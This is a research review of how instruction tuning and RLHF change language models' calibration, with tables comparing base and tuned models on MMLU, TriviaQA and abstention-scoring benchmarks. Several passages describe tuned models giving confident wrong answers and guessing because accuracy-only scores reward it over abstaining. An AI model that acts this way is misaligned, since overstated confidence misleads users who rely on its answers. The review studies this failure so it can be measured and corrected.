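| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
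| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. Stating the rule made the models more cautious, but at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below 0 without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

These results support the arithmetic of the argument, but they don't show how much of tuned models' overconfidence comes from benchmark scores, since neither paper trains the same model under two scoring rules. Guessing also differs from overconfidence. A model that guessed at every question could honestly report 20% confidence without lowering its score on an accuracy test. Accuracy scoring therefore explains models' reluctance to abstain better than it explains their inflated probabilities.

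The main reply is that users would soon abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance on even 30% of questions. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* attributes this view to Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who also argues that estimating uncertainty would greatly increase computing costs. Some methods do increase these costs, such as the check above, which runs the model three times per question.

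Xing's prediction about users is easy to build into the scoring. If an abstention loses c points instead of 0, answering has the higher expected score when p exceeds (k − c)/(1 + k). With k = 3 and c = 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. Impatient users are therefore a reason to lower the threshold, but they justify accuracy scoring, which sets it at 0, only if they consider an abstention as bad as a wrong answer.

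Kalai and colleagues also concede that a test is closer to normal use when it leaves the rule unstated, because real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

### How current factual tests score abstention

SimpleQA sorts answers into right, wrong and not attempted, but developers often quote only the accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error separately from accuracy. Calibration error is no substitute for a penalty on wrong answers, as the 2026 paper points out, because a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.

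*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers in its main score. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and partly right answers and abstentions score 0. The total, scaled from −100 to 100, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. A penalty of 1 implies that a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, though "confident" could suggest a higher threshold.

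At launch, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a model that never answered, and therefore scored 0, would have ranked fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but it answered about 49% of the questions wrong and scored about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, was 16% accurate but scored about −6 because it abstained far more often.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. The table combines the launch results with those from two 2026 versions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard and from the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

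| Leaderboard | Best net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% |
| 2026, earlier | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| 2026, later | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| Version 1.1, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |

In each of the first three rows, the model with the best net score was not the most accurate. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the last rise.

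The leaderboard also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. A model can therefore lower its rate by abstaining. On the later of the two earlier boards, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so even the leading model guesses wrongly more often than it abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

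With the same answers but a different penalty, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 at k = 3 and about −29 at k = 9. It might abstain more if the prompt stated those penalties, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test this.

Penalties for wrong answers are now at least part of a prominent general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 as one of the nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index.

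These tests depend on the model following an instruction to abstain, which a base model may ignore. To compare a base model with its tuned version fairly, a researcher can have both answer every question, extract their confidences in the same way, and apply the threshold afterwards.

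## Results on multiple-choice questions

Many published comparisons of base and tuned models use multiple-choice questions, often from MMLU, because this format makes it much easier to mark answers and extract the model's confidence.

### The first comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. It did not depend noticeably on accuracy, so a model could be well calibrated on a task it did badly on.

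OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known example of tuning harming calibration. On part of MMLU, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after tuning. Tuning barely changed the average score on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, which was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the RLHF version. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions, rising from 52% to 63% on a chemistry exam and falling from 90% to 77% in microeconomics, a drop of four questions out of 30.

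The exam scores don't show that accuracy stayed level on the MMLU questions used to measure ECE, because the exams had different questions and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI disclosed neither the tuning data nor the details of the method, so outsiders could not tell which part of the tuning had worsened calibration.

### Tuning data and answer format

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned one base model, LLaMA 7B, in several ways. They compared two datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant, cut to the same size. A GPT model generated Alpaca's requests and answers from 175 starting tasks, and volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations.

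Full training on Alpaca harmed calibration most. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further passes quickly made it worse. The harm was smaller with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With LoRA, expected calibration error (ECE) often changed by only about 0.001 from one pass to the next.

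Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca did more harm because its answers are less varied. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in who wrote them and what they ask for. They also found that RLHF after training on Alpaca did no significant further harm. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because they ran it with LoRA, which had also limited the damage from supervised fine-tuning.

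*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama and Llama 2 base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the tuned models Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Averaged over seven tasks, including MMLU, logic questions and film reviews, every tuned model had a higher expected calibration error than its base model. Among larger models, the difference in accuracy shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained.

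The prompt mattered much more for the base models. Without solved examples, they were underconfident on MMLU because they rarely began a reply with a letter. He and colleagues explain this by splitting the probability of a letter in two:

p(letter) = p(letter | reply begins with a letter) × p(reply begins with a letter).

Suppose a base model begins its answer with a letter only 20% of the time, and 70% of those letters are B. The probability of B is then 0.14, and a researcher who doesn't rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1 will record a confidence of 14%. With five solved examples in the prompt, the base models almost always began with a letter and became well calibrated. The same examples hardly changed the calibration of the tuned models. A comparison without examples can therefore make tuning look less harmful to calibration than it is, because the base model scores poorly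 without them.

He and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn the answer format without becoming overconfident. They trained copies of Llama 13B to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with answers in the form "(A)". One copy learned only from the opening bracket, one only from the letter, and one from both. On MMLU without examples, the bracket-only copy had about the same accuracy and ECE as the base model with five examples, while the other two were overconfident. In this small test, the overconfidence came from training on the letter. They did not know how to separate format from answer in free-form replies.

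### Why one study first found no consistent harm

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared seven base models with their tuned versions on five question sets, without giving the models solved examples. They first calculated ECE from the probability of each option's full text, and tuning sometimes lowered it, as with Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU and OLMo 7B on HellaSwag, where models choose the most likely continuation of a short text.

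They then made two changes. The first was to replace ECE with static calibration error, which covers the confidence in every option instead of only the top one. In the cases where ECE had fallen, this error rose or barely changed. A made-up example shows how the two measures can disagree:

| Option, by confidence | Base confidence | Base, how often right | Tuned confidence | Tuned, how often right |
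|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Third | 20% | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| Fourth | 15% | 10% | 2% | 15% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy for the top option falls from 20 points to 15, so ECE improves. But the tuned model assigns almost no probability to two options that together are correct 30% of the time, and the average gap across all four options rises from 10 points to 13.

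The second change was to use the probabilities of the option letters, because the full texts of the options are often nearly identical. For example, one MMLU question offers four masses that differ only in the power of ten, so most of each option's tokens carry no information about the choice. Oh and Hwang first tried using only the least probable token of each option, but static calibration error still fell by 1% to 6% for two models on two of the question sets. When they used the letters, the error rose for every model on every set.

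Oh and Hwang call these conditions stricter and conclude that tuning does harm calibration. Their results show that tuning consistently worsens the calibration of option-letter probabilities, but not that the earlier measurements were mistaken. The probability of an option's text is a different quantity, and a user who sees only the top answer may not care about the model's confidence in the other three. Oh and Hwang also report relative changes, so a small absolute increase in error can look large when the base model has very little error.

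### Six pairs on MMLU, with and without the chat template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measure the chat template's effect most clearly, using the three conditions described earlier. In the template condition, they start the assistant's turn with "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the letters that could follow.

| Model | Accuracy: base | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template | ECE: base | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template |
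|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

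With the plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points, as reported earlier (a point of ECE is 0.01). The template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7.

These averages combine model families with very different results. The template accounts for about half of the rise in ECE for Llama 3.1 8B and more than half for the 70B model, but only about 1% for Qwen3 4B. A researcher who tested only Llama models might conclude that the template matters as much as the changed weights.

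The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but the figures fit an ECE for the top answer alone. If a model is right 57% of the time, its Brier score averaged over all four options can't exceed about 0.36, yet the paper reports 0.381 for tuned Gemma 3 4B with the plain prompt. If the figures cover only the top answer, they imply that this model was about 95% confident and 57% accurate.

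Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured the models' confidence in each of the four options in turn, using P(True), a stated percentage, or a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The tuned models had a higher ECE than their base models in every pair with every method, with or without the template. For stated percentages, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 for the tuned models with the plain prompt, and 0.61 with the template. The template's effect was less consistent with P(True), where it lowered ECE in three of the six pairs.

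The errors are so large partly because three of the four options are wrong. A model that stated 100% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.75, and tuned Gemma 3 4B came close, at 0.71. The same paper found that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own, which suggests a remedy discussed later.

### Three more pairs, and 42 languages

The results reported by Proskurina and colleagues agree for the probabilities of the answer options but not for stated confidence. This table shows expected calibration error (ECE) before and after tuning, calculated from the option probabilities. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday reasoning questions.

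| Pair | ARC-Easy | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.016 → 0.127 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.051 → 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.077 → 0.115 |

ECE increased in all nine comparisons, whether accuracy rose, fell or barely changed. Mistral's accuracy on MMLU went from 59.6% to 59.7%, while its ECE increased by 21 points. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by 12 points, but its ECE still increased. Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by almost 3 points, even though its probabilities became more concentrated on one option.

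The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, and several base models were far too unsure of those answers, so higher confidence often helped. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked about the wrong options, where higher confidence can only hurt. Even where ECE fell, stated confidence could remain poorly calibrated. Tuned Qwen2.5 had a mean stated confidence of 69% on MMLU and an accuracy of 72%, but its ECE was 0.30, so substantial overconfidence and underconfidence must have cancelled out in the averages.

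Tuning can also raise a model's confidence on questions in languages that the tuning data barely covers. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models using only supervised fine-tuning. They tested the models on two translated versions of MMLU. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages with up to ten.

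| Model and tuning data | GlobalMMLU accuracy | GlobalMMLU ECE | MMLU-ProX accuracy | MMLU-ProX ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 32.6% | 0.051 | 13.7% | 0.040 |
| with OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.317 | 25.3% | 0.171 |
| with Tülu 3 data | 35.9% | 0.185 | 22.3% | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 35.4% | 0.041 | 23.8% | 0.150 |
| with OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.053 | 27.5% | 0.132 |
| with Tülu 3 data | 39.1% | 0.066 | 31.2% | 0.129 |
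| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 43.1% | 0.023 | 19.2% | 0.143 |
| with OpenHermes | 43.9% | 0.071 | 25.9% | 0.159 |
| with Tülu 3 data | 44.0% | 0.073 | 29.6% | 0.163 |

According to the paper's summary, confidence rose with little or no gain in accuracy. That best describes the GlobalMMLU results, especially for Llama, whose accuracy rose by less than 1 point while its ECE rose by about 5 points. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose and accuracy did not change. On MMLU-ProX, however, accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points, and Mistral's ECE fell slightly. Label smoothing, which changes the training target and is covered later, reduced ECE in every case.

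### What the probability of a letter leaves out

All the letter-based results describe a model that has to give a letter at a particular point in the text. Without this constraint, a tuned model might open with "Sure" or "The correct answer is", and the letter it eventually writes may differ from the one with the highest first-token probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *"My answer is C"* (2024), on this mismatch.

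Suppose a tuned model begins its reply to a question with these probabilities:

| First token | Probability | Letter the reply ends up choosing |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" or "The" | 0.85 | C in 80% of cases, B in 20% |
| "B" | 0.09 | B |
| "C" | 0.04 | C |
| "A" or "D" | 0.02 | A or D |

The letters have a total probability of 0.15. After rescaling, B has a confidence of 0.09 / 0.15, or 60%, so a researcher would record B as the model's answer. But the model chooses C in its written replies with a probability of 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.04, or 72%. If C is correct, a researcher using the letter method would record a fairly confident mistake, even though most users would have received the right answer.

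Not every tuned model behaves this way. He et al. found that Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat tended to begin with the letter, while the base models did not. Starting the reply with "Answer:", as Sanz-Guerrero et al. did, should also make a letter much more likely to come next. But the model might have chosen a different letter if it had written its own opening.

The problem is greater for models that reason before answering, because their probabilities before reasoning are weak predictors of their confidence afterwards.

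A simple check is to let each model reply freely to a few hundred questions, extract the letters it chooses, and count how often they match the most probable first letter. If the letters often differ, agreement among several written replies is a better guide to the confidence that matters to users.

### What holds across models, and what varies

The most consistent result is that tuning concentrates the probabilities of the options, usually by more than any gain in accuracy justifies. This generally harms calibration when the base model is well calibrated. The exceptions include Mistral on MMLU-ProX, where the base model's ECE was already 0.150, and the LLaMA model tuned for a single pass through the OpenAssistant data.

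Instruction tuning raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B by about 0.05 in three studies: Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test with the plain prompt, Proskurina and colleagues' test on MMLU, and the multilingual test on GlobalMMLU. The increase varied less across studies than the starting ECE, which ranged from 0.005 to 0.066. Part of this agreement may be luck, because the prompts differed and the multilingual study used its own tuning.

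Larger models seem to suffer less. In all three of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' families, the larger model had the smaller rise in ECE. But larger models are also more accurate, which leaves less room for overconfidence. A model that is right 74% of the time can be overconfident by at most 26 points, even if it is always certain. If the figures are for the top answer, the tuned models' ECE with the plain prompt can be compared with this limit:

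| Family | Smaller model, share of limit | Larger model, share of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 38% | 37% |
| Qwen3 | 79% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 | 89% | 87% |

By this measure, model size makes almost no difference for Llama and Gemma, and model family matters much more. Instruction-tuned Gemma 3 nearly always has confidence close to 100%, and the 27B version has a lower ECE than the 4B version mainly because it is right more often.

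Model families differ in both base training and tuning, so these results can't separate the effects of the two. Oh and Hwang found that the ranking of models by relative harm was almost the same on every question set, with OLMo 7B always harmed the most and Qwen2 72B the least. They attribute this to differences in tuning data and methods. The multilingual study suggests that the base model also matters. Tuning on the same OpenHermes data raised ECE on GlobalMMLU by 27 points for Gemma 2 2B, 5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1 for Mistral 7B. The choice of data also had a large effect on Gemma, whose ECE rose by only 13 points with the Tülu 3 data, but it made little difference to the other two models.

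## Results on free-form questions

Results vary more when a model has to write its own answer. Some researchers found that calibration error rose sharply after tuning, while others found that it rose slightly or fell.

### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

Cole and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version that Google had trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. They tested both models on NQ-Open questions that annotators had judged to have a single meaning, and on AmbigQA, which includes questions with several meanings, such as where "the new Fallout game" takes place. For these questions, the prompt encouraged the model to write down an interpretation before answering, and an answer counted as right if it matched the reference for any interpretation.

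Instruction tuning raised exact-match accuracy from 51.7% to 65.8% on NQ-Open and from 44.8% to 57.6% on AmbigQA. The table gives results for string probability and for agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's main answer.

| Question set and confidence measure | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, string probability | 0.141 → 0.098 | 0.843 → 0.833 | 44% → 71% |
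| NQ-Open, agreement | 0.103 → 0.137 | 0.830 → 0.797 | 45% → 71% |
| AmbigQA, string probability | 0.316 → 0.356 | 0.731 → 0.698 | 17% → 27% |
| AmbigQA, agreement | 0.120 → 0.137 | 0.821 → 0.794 | 26% → 53% |

Cole and colleagues conclude that tuning worsened calibration when they used string probability. It did on AmbigQA, but on NQ-Open calibration error fell by about 4 points.

Even on AmbigQA, the problem was probably underconfidence. The team also marked the base model's answers by a stricter rule, which accepted only the reference for the interpretation closest to the model's own. Accuracy and ECE both fell by 2.9 points. Lower accuracy reduces ECE only when confidence was already too low, so the base model's mean confidence was about 13%, compared with an accuracy of 45%. This low figure is plausible because the string often included the interpretation as well as the answer. If Flan-PaLM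 was also underconfident, its mean confidence was about 22%, so tuning raised confidence by 9 points and accuracy by 13.

Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers reduced Flan-PaLM's ECE on AmbigQA from 0.356 to 0.137 and nearly doubled the share of questions the model could answer at 80% accuracy. By this measure, tuning made calibration slightly worse on both sets, by 3.4 and 1.7 points. Cole and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from studies that sampled at 1.

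AUROC fell in all four rows while coverage rose. Flan-PaLM's confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the model answered correctly so much more often that it could still answer many more questions at the same accuracy.

### Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF

Tian and colleagues compared the Llama 2 70B base model with Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Wang and Holmes, who later revisited the experiment, reported that the chat model's ECE was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the base model's on all three sets. The chat model's ECE was 0.151 on TriviaQA, 0.266 on SciQ and 0.405 on TruthfulQA. Its confidence was also less useful for selective prediction than the base model's.

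Tuning at least tripled the ECE on TriviaQA, since the base model's ECE can't have been much above 0.05. On TruthfulQA, the chat model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points.

### Llama 3.1 70B with graded answers

Wang and Holmes asked whether the harm would look as large if they measured calibration by the usefulness of whole answers. They tested Llama 3.1 70B before and after tuning on the same three sets plus NQ-Open and CoQA, with up to 1,000 questions from each. They calculated the generalised ECE described earlier, comparing the expected and realised utility of one randomly drawn answer per question. They used ten samples at temperature 1 to represent the model's distribution of answers, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

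Wang and Holmes resampled the questions 10,000 times to get 95% intervals for each result. The prompt asked for answers on a single line, but the replies varied in form except on SciQ, and some ran to several sentences. They also checked that the judge's ratings agreed with human perception.

Calibration worsened much less than it had for Llama 2, except on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to attract false answers. TruthfulQA was also the only benchmark on which tuning significantly raised utility. Because overconfidence grew there while realised utility rose, expected utility must have risen even more. Tuning therefore increased the agreement among the model's sampled answers more than it increased their correctness.

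Selective prediction stayed about the same or improved on every set, whereas Tian and colleagues had found that it got worse. Tuning Llama 3.1 70B would therefore not have hurt a user who rejects the least confident answers, even on TruthfulQA. As with Flan-PaLM, these results don't prove that confidence became better at identifying errors.

Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model from Google, often became better calibrated after tuning. On TriviaQA and SciQ, its answers seemed to vary about as much as before but were generally better. Expected utility depends on how consistent the sampled answers are, so it would have stayed about the same while realised utility rose. For example, if expected utility stays at 0.70 and realised utility rises from 0.60 to 0.68, overconfidence falls from 10 points to 2. Better answers can therefore improve the calibration of an overconfident base model even if its confidence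 doesn't change.

### Did earlier work overestimate the harm?

Wang and Holmes suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of tuning on calibration. Their results are good evidence that the large rises in ECE found for Llama 2 don't occur in every model. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a difference in ECE is around 3 or 4 points, so the samples were big enough to detect such a rise.

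It is much less clear that the Llama 2 figures were too high. Wang and Holmes changed both the model and the confidence measure, and they did not apply their measure to Llama 2. A different tuning recipe could have produced the smaller rise even if both teams had measured confidence the same way.

The two measures are also more alike than Wang and Holmes suggest. They describe the earlier one as the calibration of token probabilities, and Tian and colleagues call their values log probabilities. But according to their methods section, Tian and colleagues drew ten answers, used a language model to merge those with the same meaning, and took the share of the most common one. They also used the term "log probabilities" for GPT-3.5's confidences, which they had estimated by sampling. The Llama 2 comparison therefore probably allowed for differences in wording too.

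One remaining difference is that Tian and colleagues scored the most common answer, while Wang and Holmes scored one drawn at random. Suppose a model gives one answer in 80% of its samples and another in 20%, and these shares are taken as its confidence. Suppose also that, across many such questions, the first answer is right 60% of the time and the second 20%. The most common answer is then overconfident by 20 points. A randomly drawn answer has the same 20-point gap in 80% of cases and no gap in the other 20%, so its ECE is 16 points.

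Graded marking can reduce the figure further. In the earlier example, the lenient judge would reduce the 16 points to about 13. These effects could explain part of the contrast between the studies, but in this example most of the gap remains. Differences between the models probably explain more of the contrast, but confirming this would require testing both models with both measures.

The two teams also disagree about whether a tuned model's stated confidence is better than its sampled confidence. Tian and colleagues found that it often is, while Wang and Holmes found that sampling generally gave the lowest calibration error, except on TruthfulQA. Here the prompt explains much of the difference. Wang and Holmes asked for the answer in one turn and the confidence in the next, and the earlier results for GPT-3.5 show that this version performs worse than asking for both at once:

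| ECE for GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Stated, one turn | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated, two turns | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |

With two turns, stated confidence is much worse than sampling on SciQ and only slightly better on the other two sets. Wang and Holmes found fairly similar results with newer models.

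### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, with over 650 evaluations of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and from Google. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Two question sets were factual (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two were mathematical (GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level problems). They measured calibration with smooth ECE, and confidence by how much 50 sampled answers agreed in meaning.

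Almost all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a full sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, and calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. A small base model may get most of SimpleQA wrong, but its sampled answers will then usually differ, so its confidence will also be low.

Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Among the overconfident models, accuracy affected calibration mainly by limiting how far confidence could exceed it, as in the multiple-choice results for Gemma 3. Tuning can therefore harm calibration much more on hard questions, where accuracy is lower.

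Reasoning before answering upset calibration on the mathematical sets, even in base models. Here is the pattern that Nakkiran and colleagues found:

| Model and answer style | GSM8K | OpenMathInstruct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, direct answer | Well calibrated | Well calibrated |
| Base, reasoning first | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Tuned, reasoning first | Underconfident | Overconfident |

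Underconfidence is not very worrying here because the most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right. No configuration was mostly underconfident on the factual sets.

Measuring confidence by meaning can't fully explain the small changes in Llama 3.1 70B, because this study also measured it that way. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA, which they expected to behave differently because it consists of common misconceptions.

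If Gemma 2 27B's calibration improved because its answers got better while their variety stayed the same, the base model must have been overconfident, unlike almost all the base models in this larger study. The prompt may explain the difference, since the five solved examples Nakkiran and colleagues used make it easier for a base model to answer properly.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

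Huang and colleagues studied wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence, the mistakes most likely to mislead a user. They tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 12,509 questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Each model generated its answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, and its confidence was the geometric mean of those tokens' probabilities.

The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. The fourth column below, calculated from the reported counts, shows the share of wrong answers among those given with at least 95% confidence.

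| Pair | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

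Tuned Qwen3 8B gave 35 times as many confident wrong answers as its base model, because it gave 3.6 times as many confident answers and each was 9.9 times as likely to be wrong. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a better measure of miscalibration than the raw count, since giving more confident answers is harmless if they are right. Among answers given with at least 95% confidence, a calibrated model would get at most about 5% wrong. All five base models met that standard, and none of the tuned models did.

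Many of the wrong answers were closely related to the right one. Tuned Qwen3 8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with 98.7% confidence, although the capital is Regina. On PopQA, confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, those with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

### Why did accuracy fall?

All five tuned models were 8 to 11 points less accurate than their base models, which is surprising because tuning raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy by 13 to 14 points and usually raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions. If something in the test put the tuned models at a disadvantage, it could also have inflated their calibration error.

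The prompts are one possible cause. The base models' prompts included two solved examples, while the chat prompts that Huang and colleagues published contain only an instruction and the question, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of examples.

String matching may also have affected the results. The software looked for the reference answer or one of its recorded aliases, so it could miss a right answer in an unlisted form. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors, 100 from each family, and confirmed that 493 (98.6%) were wrong. Faulty marking therefore can't explain the rise in confident errors. But the annotators did not review the less confident errors, which were far more numerous. Tuned Mistral 7B had 11,605 of these, and its fall in accuracy would disappear if the software had wrongly rejected about a fifth of them, on top of any similar mistakes it made in marking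 the base model. That is a high rate for a method that accepts aliases, but the review doesn't rule it out.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from the same paper. A breakdown by question set covers four of the five pairs, and in it every tuned model is more accurate than its base model. Combining PopQA and TriviaQA gives these totals:

| Pair | Accuracy in the breakdown | Confident errors in the breakdown | Increase in the breakdown | Increase in the main results |
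|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36% → 48% | 63 → 1,630 | 26-fold | 14-fold |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% → 51% | 92 → 924 | 10-fold | 35-fold |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% → 51% | 23 → 672 | 29-fold | 16-fold |
| Qwen3 14B | 47% → 57% | 113 → 1,130 | 10-fold | 20-fold |

Base Mistral 7B is right 52% of the time in one set of results and 36% in the other, though both use the same number of questions from the same sources. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. A change in the prompts or the marking might cause a gap this large, but a few marking errors could not.

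Confident errors rose at least tenfold and ECE rose sharply in both versions, so the direction of the result is sound. The exact multiples are unreliable because they depend on very small counts for the base models. For example, base Llama 3.1 8B has 38 confident errors in the main results, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in the comparison of training stages. The tuned model's 596 confident errors are about 16, 26 and 9 times those counts, respectively. The ranking of models is also unreliable, since Qwen3 8B has the largest increase in one table and nearly the smallest in the other.

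### How much came from the chat template?

Huang and colleagues also tested models from three families with and without a chat template. The counts for Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B match those in the breakdown, so they should not be mixed with the main results. The Llama model in this test is the older Llama 3 8B.

| Confident errors | Base, with examples | Tuned, bare question | Tuned, chat template |
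|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The changed weights account for part of the overconfidence, but the counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that they account for most of it. Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the template can't be the whole cause. But switching from the base to the tuned model with a bare question accounts for only 51% of the total increase in confident errors for Mistral, 15% for Llama and 34% for Qwen. The rest appeared when the researchers added the template and its instruction.

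Even these percentages don't fully separate the effect of the changed weights from that of the prompt. The bare prompt left out the instruction and solved examples that the base models received. A tuned model that isn't told to give only a name may write a sentence, which can lower its geometric mean below 95% and remove some equally confident mistakes from the count. On MMLU, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave both versions the same plain prompt, the changed weights accounted for most of the rise in ECE.

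### Does sampling stop detecting errors after tuning?

Huang and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers have many different meanings, separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned models, which is barely better than guessing. This result would be alarming if it applied to all questions.

It is unclear which questions these figures cover. The passage is about resampling confident errors, and the detailed tables give similar values for tuned models (0.535 and 0.516) only for answers that already had at least 95% confidence. Selecting answers this way removes most of the variation that a confidence measure could use.

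Across all questions, tuned models' confidence still helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If a user divides tuned Mistral 7B's answers in the main results into those with at least 95% confidence and the rest, the published counts imply an AUROC of about 0.67 for this crude split, compared with 0.60 for the base model. This calculation uses token probabilities instead of semantic entropy, so it doesn't contradict the 0.51, but it does show that the 0.51 doesn't mean confidence generally fails after tuning. The results for Flan-PaLM and Llama 3.1 70B support the same conclusion.

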